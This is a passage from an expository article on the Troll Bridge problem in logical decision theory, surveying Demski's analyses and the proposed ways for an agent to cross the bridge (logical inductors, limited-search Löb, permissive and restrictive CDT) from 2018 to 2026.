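3. It crossed because it was exploring or because P(cross) = 0.
4. If it was exploring, the troll blows up the bridge. If P(cross) = 0, PA has refuted a crossing that actually takes place and that PA can verify, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge as well.
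5. So □B implies B, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

From then on the agent crosses only when it explores, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion. The explosions seem to confirm a false belief about crossing, even though exploration was supposed to expose false beliefs about untried actions.

### Does a logical inductor stop crossing?

Both proofs assume an agent that knows everything PA can prove, but Demski says the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find the Löbian one. He applies this to an exploring version of LIDT that faces the bridge repeatedly. This agent may cross for a long time, collecting its 10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

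Demski omits the proof of this from the 2019 post, where he calls the case a little more complicated. He had already sketched a proof for a related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), posted under his username. That agent consults its logical inductor twice. It first chooses a policy using the early state of the market, after only f(n) steps, where f grows slowly, like the logarithm of n. The policy then uses the later state, after n steps, to choose an action. The reward in round n is 5 for staying off the bridge, 0 for crossing while exploring and 10 for any other crossing.

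Suppose a proof that crossing in round n yields 0 is found by step f(n). If n is large enough, the early market has taken the proof into account and chooses a policy of not crossing. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, and it gets 0. So if such a proof exists, crossing does yield 0, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. A slower-growing f delays the discovery, but as long as f keeps growing, the agent eventually finds the proof, even if it starts out confident that crossing is safe.

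Demski warned that he had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, didn't believe it. He thought that the words "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care, and he asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money really wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that the answer depends on the inductor. If the price of a statement jumps to $1 as soon as the statement is proved, a proof that crossing is bad eliminates the rich trader at once. If prices only approach $1 quickly, he expected much the same result, but he could see how the difference might block the proof.

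*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) concludes that the inductor whose prices jump probably does refuse to cross. It also identifies an unexpected loophole in the standard inductor that has the same effect. The standard algorithm limits each trader's bets according to how much the trader could lose in any world consistent with the proofs so far. Once a statement has been proved, a bet on it can't lose in any such world, so the limit no longer applies. A small trader can then buy an enormous number of shares in the statement and overwhelm the rich trader. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore make the agent believe it, which is the link required to apply Löb's theorem.

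The loophole also undermines Garrabrant's example with the two bills. When a proof appears that taking the 10 yields 10, a small trader can outbid the rich trader in the same way. The author suspected that the order in which proofs arrive could push any logical inductor towards either bill.

There is a good case that LIDT stops crossing, but it consists of an unchecked sketch for a related agent and an analysis hedged with "probably" and "appears". The result also depends on details of the inductor. The same post describes a modified version, with a cap on the size of trades, that seems to keep crossing.

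### Can a limited reasoner escape?

Readers of the 2019 post raised a simpler objection, that an agent can cross without a proof of safety if it is fairly confident. A rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99% chance of success would be enough, and surviving would give the agent some outside confirmation that its logic is sound. Demski agreed that it seems the agent should cross. But an agent that is unsure about logic still accepts proofs, so once it finds the Löbian proof, it has no uncertainty left to act on.

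One reader later made the objection more precise. The argument needs the step from □B to B, which can fail if □ means "PA proves", because a limited agent may cross before it has found the proof. If □ means "the agent's search finds a proof", the step holds, but a limited search finds only finitely many proofs, so Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply.

Demski accepted the second reading and pointed to a version of the theorem for limited searches, by Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Roughly, if f is a computable function that grows fast enough, the theorem reads:

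If PA proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof system must be able to write large numbers compactly and to use abbreviations.

Critch illustrates the theorem with FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program whose code it can read. FairBot searches for a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to need the other to cooperate first, which would make both searches fail. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and all of them, like him, got it wrong at first.

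In Troll Bridge, p(k) would be the statement that crossing yields −10 for an agent whose search has limit k. One proof covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits, so the proof fits within a large enough limit. The argument may not apply to an agent with a small limit, and Demski admitted that it needs further assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof. The theorem answers the objection that Löbian arguments can't work for limited reasoners, but it doesn't settle the disputed step for LIDT, which is how the market reacts to a proof.

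### Why a plain learner doesn't count

Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error, from rewards alone, without proving anything about themselves. Such a program doesn't need a chicken rule, but it does need to explore. If a troll blows up the bridge whenever the program crosses it to explore, that can keep the program from ever learning to cross.

Demski doesn't count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, because the result depends on the learner's initial expectations. If it starts out expecting a high enough reward from crossing, it crosses in ordinary rounds, gets the reward and keeps crossing. A logical agent becomes certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, whatever it believed at first.

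A troll that punished every crossing not backed by a record of successful ones would make the learner's failure inevitable too, because no learner could ever build up such a record. Demski finds this uninteresting, since a learner that stops crossing after being punished every time isn't reasoning badly.

### The dilemma

All the logical agents that fail at the bridge use some form of the chicken rule, and Demski describes the result as a catch-22. An agent without the rule is open to spurious proofs, as in the 5-and-10 problem, but adding the rule creates a dumb way to take every action, and a troll that punishes the agent for acting that way leads to a new Löbian proof.

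He is reluctant to conclude that the rule should be dropped. Spurious proofs are much more common than trolls, so dropping the rule would require another way to block those proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals. Some candidates for such a theory have Troll Bridge problems of their own, as the trolljecture did.

The alternative is to accept that the problem is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning. In the comments, Demski was more inclined to say this than to call the agent's prediction reasonable or to hope that uncertainty would remove the problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals but still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning".

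## Proposed ways across the bridge, 2018 to 2026

Every version of the Troll Bridge proof depends on the premise □B → B, where B is the statement that the bridge explodes if the agent crosses. The premise holds because a proof of B would make the agent expect an explosion, so it would then cross only for a reason the troll punishes. Since 2018, several people have proposed ways to block this argument so that an agent can get across.

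### A market that can resist a proof

*Passing Troll Bridge* blocks the argument at the step where a proof changes the agent's beliefs. The post's modified inductor limits how many shares a trader can move at once, based on the trader's wealth, so that a small trader can't outbid everyone after a proof. In this version of the problem, the agent gets 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying off the bridge and 0 if it crosses while exploring.

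The author adds a rich trader, called the enforcer, to keep the agent crossing. The enforcer buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and will have spent all its money if the price reaches 50.5 cents. Until that money runs out, the estimated value of crossing stays at or above 0.505, so the agent crosses. Other traders can push the price down only by selling shares to the enforcer for 51 cents or less. Most crossings are deliberate and therefore safe, so most of these shares pay $1 and the sellers lose money. Even if B were proved, the enforcer could keep buying and the agent would still cross safely, so □B no longer implies B.

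The argument needs a result like gambler's ruin, the theorem that a gambler who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke, to show that the other traders almost never become as rich as the enforcer if the enforcer starts with enough money. The author was "extremely confident" of this but didn't prove it. The argument also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market faster than news of safe crossings, since otherwise the enforcer could run out of money while waiting for its winnings.

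With the cap, the market is no longer a true logical inductor, because prices of proved statements approach $1 so slowly that a trader with rapidly growing bets can exploit the difference. According to the author, all the theorems in the original paper on logical induction still hold, because their proofs can use traders that make only modest bets. Even so, the author called the construction "horribly hacky" and expected the true solution to eliminate exploration.

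Demski has a more general objection to this kind of solution, which *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes as reasoning logically "with some looseness". A market that prices a proved statement below $1 offers traders a guaranteed profit, so tightening the link between proofs and prices should be an improvement, but at the bridge it makes the agent fail. Demski knows of no principle that justifies a loose link in this one case, and he wants an agent that can cross while fully respecting logic.

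A similar dispute arose over *Pitfalls with Proofs*, a 2022 introduction to spurious proofs and Troll Bridge. A reader asked whether the problem would go away if the agent, being fallible, acted on a proof with only 99.9% probability. The post's author agreed that this can block Löbian proofs, but repeated Demski's complaint that such adjustments are ad hoc. The reader replied that no adjustment is necessary, since even an agent designed to follow proofs strictly can't be certain that nothing will go wrong. This is a better reason for looseness, but it doesn't help much against a troll. An accident is as dumb a reason to cross as a random choice, and if the troll punishes accidents, the proof for the exploring agent works again.

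### Thinking less

A commenter named chantiel suggested that an EDT agent could cross if it controlled what it thought about. The agent would reason that the troll punishes only agents that cross for bad reasons, and that its own reasons are usually good, so it would probably be fine. It would then stop thinking before it found the Löbian proof.

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski asked how the agent would know when to stop. Thinking more is usually a good idea, and if the agent stops because it has seen where the proof leads, it has stopped too late. The suggestion assumes that the agent can reason exactly as far as is useful, which is a hard unsolved problem. The proof is also short, so the agent may find it before first considering whether to stop.

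chantiel then made the idea more concrete. The agent would have a special action, "stop thinking about this", and would regularly use EDT to decide whether to take it. Demski replied that ordinary EDT has to finish calculating its expectations before it can choose anything, so the agent would need a theory such as logical induction, in which beliefs improve with time. But early beliefs in such a theory are poor. The agent would have to stop early to avoid the proof, and it couldn't stop early without acting on bad beliefs. If it wrongly decided that some line of thought was harmful, it would also have no way to discover the mistake.

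chantiel's other idea was to let the agent find the proof and then undo the damage. It would restore its earlier beliefs, mark that line of reasoning as forbidden and think about something else. It couldn't do this with all bad news without deluding itself, so it would use EDT to choose a sensible rule for when to roll back.

Demski saw a dilemma. If the agent restores its earlier state exactly, it will find the same proof again. If it leaves a mark, it may work out from the mark what it was supposed to forget. Real forgetting can also be harmful. Suppose a powerful predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realised this scheme exists. An agent that realises this and then forgets it no longer knows which action earns the reward, and the predictor will still punish it for choosing the wrong one.

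chantiel did have one point that these replies leave standing. The original proof infers that an agent that crosses despite a proof of B must have used the chicken rule. If the agent avoids such proofs, it may instead have crossed because it declined to follow that line of thought, and the inference fails. chantiel wasn't sure whether a more complicated proof would still catch the agent. Demski accepted that there were many things to try along these lines.

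### Eisenstat's case for CDT

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, in Demski's broad sense of a theory with its own notion of counterfactuals. If an agent's estimate of the outcome of crossing doesn't have to follow from what it can prove, the agent can cross despite a proof of B.

The obvious difficulty is saying where the counterfactuals come from. Gurkenglas proposed adding an order of causation to logic and having the agent accept only proofs about its payoff that never run from effect to cause. This would block the step from the agent's crossing back to its reason for crossing, but it requires a definition of what causes what among mathematical facts. A later commenter pointed out that some diagram of logical causes does give the right answer at the bridge, but that nobody knows a formal method for finding it.

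For a long time, Demski rejected Eisenstat's argument for this reason, but he gradually realised that Eisenstat wasn't looking for the one correct set of counterfactuals. The axioms of probability only require beliefs to fit together, so the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to one, but rain can have any probability. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise allow many different opinions about what would happen and rule out only the incoherent ones.

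Demski calls the most tolerant version of this view permissive CDT. Write C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be the case". The basic axiom is:

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

If an agent believes the bridge would hold if the agent crossed, and it crosses, the bridge must hold. The agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking it. The theory may have other axioms, but they must be weak enough to let an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

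A permissive agent has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. It doesn't need the rule, because its counterfactuals are still defined for actions it knows it won't take. It experiments only when the information seems worth it. Demski regards this as an advantage, since an agent forced to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

### Why counterfactuals can't be completely free

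Demski nevertheless thinks permissive CDT is wrong, because a bookmaker can exploit it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, even though together they guarantee a loss. Demski argues that a bookmaker can construct one against any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation. Roughly, the agent puts two prices on the same payoff, so the bookmaker can buy from it at the lower price and sell to it at the higher. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive view, came to accept this argument.

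Newcomb's problem shows how the two expectations can come apart. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the small box holds $1 and the big box holds either $10 or nothing. An agent that thinks in terms of physical causes regards the contents as fixed, so it always expects an extra dollar from taking both boxes:

- C(payoff | one box) = 10 × P(one box)
- C(payoff | both boxes) = 1 + 10 × P(one box)

If the agent is almost sure that it will take one box, it thinks that taking both would get it $11. But if it learned that it had taken both, it would expect only $1, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice.

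Experience may not correct the error. Demski imagines a logical inductor in which most of the money is bet on the physical hypothesis, while one trader bets that the agent would get $10 for one box and $1 for both. The agent takes one box and gets $10. The market then settles on $11 as what both boxes would have brought, so the trader who bet on $1 loses money despite being right. An ordinary bet conditional on taking both boxes would have been refunded. Demski wasn't certain of this analysis, and a commenter questioned how the market would set its prices. Demski replied that he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose out.

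Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, questioned the Dutch book argument, asking why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer. Demski conceded this weakness, but thought that arguments of this kind had led to so many appealing principles that they deserved some trust.

If he is right, counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree. The simplest way to guarantee this is to compute the counterfactual expectations from the conditional ones, as EDT does, but EDT agents don't cross the bridge.

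### Equal in practice, different in hypothetical cases

Demski proposes making the two expectations agree without computing one from the other. They should match in every situation the agent actually faces, but may differ in situations that are only assumed inside a proof.

He illustrates this with an agent that chooses by its counterfactual expectations, which are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying off. Its conditional expectations happen to be the same, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Suppose the troll punishes only crossings under the chicken rule, and PA tries the usual argument:

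1. Suppose □B. The agent respects logic, so its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. In the original proof, it followed that the agent must have used the chicken rule, because crossing looked worse than staying off. Here the *counterfactual* expectation for crossing is still +10, so the agent crosses because crossing looks better.
4. The troll leaves the bridge alone, and U = +10.
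5. So □B doesn't imply B, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Because the proof fails, the conditional expectation stays at +10 instead of falling to −10, which matches the counterfactual expectation. The two differ only under the assumption in step 1, which never comes true.

The proof also fails when the troll checks PA's consistency. PA can verify that this agent crosses regardless of what has been proved, so B amounts to the statement that PA is inconsistent, which PA can't prove if it is sound.

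The example shows that an agent can respect logic, avoid the Dutch book and still cross. But Demski chose the two sets of numbers to agree, so the example doesn't explain why they should. He wants a theory, which he calls restrictive CDT, that makes them converge as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback. It would keep the axiom about C(A|B) and add constraints strong enough to correct the error in Newcomb's problem, without forcing the agent to accept a counterfactual whenever it has proved the corresponding implication. If they did force this, a proof of B would again be enough to keep the agent off the bridge.

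In 2021, Demski called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided that the mathematics worked out. He said he had not constructed a theory in which it did, but he had two ideas for doing so, which were to look for additional axioms or to change how an inductor handles conditional bets.

Normally, a bet on A given B combines a bet that both will happen with a hedge that returns the money if B doesn't. If PA proves that B rules out A, the first part becomes worthless and the conditional probability drops to zero. Demski proposed a single contract that traders can't split, which pays if A and B both happen and gives a refund if B doesn't. After a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, a trader could bet heavily on the explosion, but would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. If every crossing that takes place is safe, the market's conditional probability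 of a safe crossing can stay high despite the proof.

This means giving up the usual ratio formula for conditional probability. Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition because it is undefined when P(B) is zero, but as far as Demski knew, they still accepted it in all other cases. Treating conditional beliefs as basic has some intuitive support. *Counterfactual Induction*, which builds a market around the proof-length counterfactuals that Troll Bridge was invented to refute, observes that people who wonder how a timber shortage would affect pencil prices imagine the shortage rather than divide one probability by another. Even so, Demski admitted that his contract "sounds like a huge hack". An agent that used it would probably still need the chicken rule, though the rule would no longer be the only possible explanation for a crossing.

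### Can the troll adapt?

The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations disagree. Demski considers this unfair, because the troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does. EDT agents don't cross, so no agent could cross safely, and not crossing would be right.

chantiel tried to show that Demski's agent fails even without such a troll. If PA proves B and the agent crosses anyway, its counterfactuals don't match reality, which is surely a bad reason for crossing. Demski found a mistake in this argument. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion shows that the counterfactuals disagree with the *proof*. To show that they disagree with reality, one would first have to establish that the bridge really explodes, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

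chantiel accepted the correction but was still uneasy. The agent would have conclusive evidence that crossing costs it 10 and would go on believing that it would gain 10. Why trust its judgement about anything else? Demski replied that this was precisely the sacrifice he was making, and that any solution needs something like it, including chantiel's own proposals to stop thinking or roll back. By matching reality, he meant that the agent's predictions come true when it acts on them. An agent that has safely crossed many such bridges has good evidence for its prediction. And if the theory works, it never sees a proof to the contrary.

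Another commenter raised a harder problem. The agent's counterfactuals must come from some method of reasoning, X. If X resembles ordinary logic closely enough, a troll can blow up the bridge whenever X is inconsistent, and the proof can be repeated inside X. Keeping X separate from PA doesn't help, because the agent still acts on X's conclusions.

Demski answered that X can be much weaker than ordinary logic, and so need not support the proof. But he agreed that the concern was serious. An inductor that came to believe strongly in something like PA would be vulnerable again, and in his own system the wrong initial distribution of money among the traders could have the same effect. He was making it *permissible* for a rational agent to cross, without showing that refusing is irrational. Showing that would require principles that contradict the Troll Bridge proof, and he had none to propose.

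The commenter thought that this gave too much weight to the agent's starting beliefs. An agent that starts out expecting +10 for crossing does well, but giving it that number doesn't explain how it ought to reason. Demski hoped that the agent could learn the right expectations. If its counterfactual and conditional expectations kept disagreeing, it would be worth crossing occasionally to find out which was right, and experience would bring the two into agreement. This assumes that the agent cares enough about the future to accept losses from experiments, and that it isn't afraid of making a mistake it can't undo.

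### Agents that don't respect logic

An agent built on Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, might not have to deal with any of this. Such an agent learns from hypotheses that describe only part of its environment, and the theory is meant to ensure that it eventually does about as well as its best hypothesis guarantees. Demski had written that a meaningful solution to Troll Bridge must respect logic, and that infra-Bayesianism doesn't. Kosoy asked for an example of an infra-Bayesian agent failing for this reason.

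He had none. He said it was hard to pose an interesting version of the problem for such agents, not that they were defective. The obvious translation is a troll that punishes exploration, which he had already dismissed for ordinary reinforcement learning. He found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cross without trouble, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them off the bridge.

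This would get the agent across without explaining what is wrong with the Löbian argument. Demski expects a highly capable learning system to end up using logic internally, even if its designers never built it in, and one could then ask how that reasoning avoids the problem. He didn't insist that AI alignment requires an answer. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what would come of it.

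### After 2021

*Pitfalls with Proofs* presents Demski's proposal as the solution. In its example, a robot named Rob may cross the bridge inside the hypothetical even if this contradicts what he has proved there, since only real contradictions matter. Rob's counterfactual expectations are his prior beliefs about the bridge. Demski had wanted the agent to learn these expectations from experience, under constraints he had not yet found, so the post explains his idea but does not supply the missing theory.

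Readers of Demski's 2021 post later asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics. One of them described a theory that would keep conditional and counterfactual expectations consistent with each other and handle the bridge correctly. The reader said the theory wasn't fully formalised and didn't cover how an agent would learn its counterfactuals.
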